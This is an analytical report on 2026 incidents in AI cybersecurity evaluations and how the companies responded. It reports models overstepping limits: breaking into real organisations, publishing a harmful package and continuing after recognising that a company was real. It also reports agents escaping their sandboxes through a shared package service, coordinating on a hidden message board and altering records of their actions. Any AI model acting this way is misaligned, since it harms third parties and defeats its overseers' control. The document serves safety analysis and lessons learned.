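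Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that the network was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open. In six runs, the earliest in April, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

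In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and took data from its systems. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it later concluded that it was in a simulation. It did so partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was invented. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding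 that the company was real.

In these incidents, models caused harm because they mistook real systems for simulated ones. The instructions made this mistake more likely, and a model that trusted them had some reason to discount signs that its targets were real.

Anthropic has changed its interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how far they act as their developers intend). In September it wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The two explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the attacks possible and Opus 4.7 carried on after it had evidence that the company was real. The newest of the three models was the only one to stop, which is encouraging, but the models faced different tasks and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

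### Agents that were meant to be isolated

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the larger incident, which began during cybersecurity evaluations in the company's own test systems. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. However, all the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. In July 2026, agents used this service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

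OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it valid. The agents got out through unknown flaws in the package service, which such a test could easily miss. A sandbox that holds one model may also fail to hold a more capable one, so past success is only limited evidence that it will be safe for the next model.

METR, which evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

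Faults in the test gave the agents a reason to try to get out of the test environment. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. METR found that some had no valid solution. Many agents had already worked out the answer they needed to submit, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the further work could not improve their scores. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online.

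The failure also had warning signs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents sending each other messages and making forbidden connections to the internet. When the package service failed in early July, the people who responded did not understand what these signs meant. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

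METR's account also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, although they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

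In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had made some of their actions look like different ones. METR found only small changes, but investigators normally treat a recording of a black-box system as independent of the system, and some of these agents could alter the recording.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first signs of a problem. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it had resumed testing by the end of August and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Outside testers must now check the isolation before every evaluation, keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, define what a model may access and monitor its actions continuously, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access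 Live Systems*. Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see what a model does.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model targeted real developers. Better isolation of tests meant to be offline would therefore not have prevented this incident. The safety of tests with internet access depends on clear limits and on someone monitoring them.

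OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes and networks more strictly. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that use tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

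No such monitor was running on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved some of its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the result is more like a good fit to calibration data than a validation. A stricter check would use a different incident.

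Most of these changes concern containment, which is separate from credibility. Tests in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still wrongly predict how a model will behave in use. The closest binding rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Unlike NASA's standard, the Act does not require a statement of the conditions an evaluation covers, or a warning when someone applies the result outside them.

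Such a warning would be useful for these incidents too. OpenAI found afterwards that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The tests had deliberately left out many safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the results are good evidence of ability but a poor estimate of how often the same models would attack anyone in ordinary use.

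### Why accidents do not give a failure rate

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed involved unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This does not show how likely a model with an open connection is to attack someone, because Anthropic does not say in how many runs the connection was really open. If it was open in only 1,000, the rate among those would be 0.6%. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, so they are not independent evidence.

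The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents is even harder to use for estimating a rate. METR estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but those on the message board did not act independently. They shared discoveries, assigned one another work and sometimes overcame one another's doubts, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

The choice of what to count also mattered for Columbia. Managers had justified earlier flights partly on the grounds that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 missions. By the 3/n rule, 112 harmless trials would limit the risk to about 2.7% per flight. But the relevant trials were flights that lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank, and NASA knew of only four before Columbia's last launch. With four harmless cases, the upper limit on the chance of disaster from each such loss is 53% at 95% confidence. The board later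 found two more cases in old pictures, which would have lowered the limit only to 39%.

Reports of AI incidents also depend on what companies look for. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. To estimate a rate from such a log, researchers would also need to know how many runs could have gone wrong in the same way but did not.
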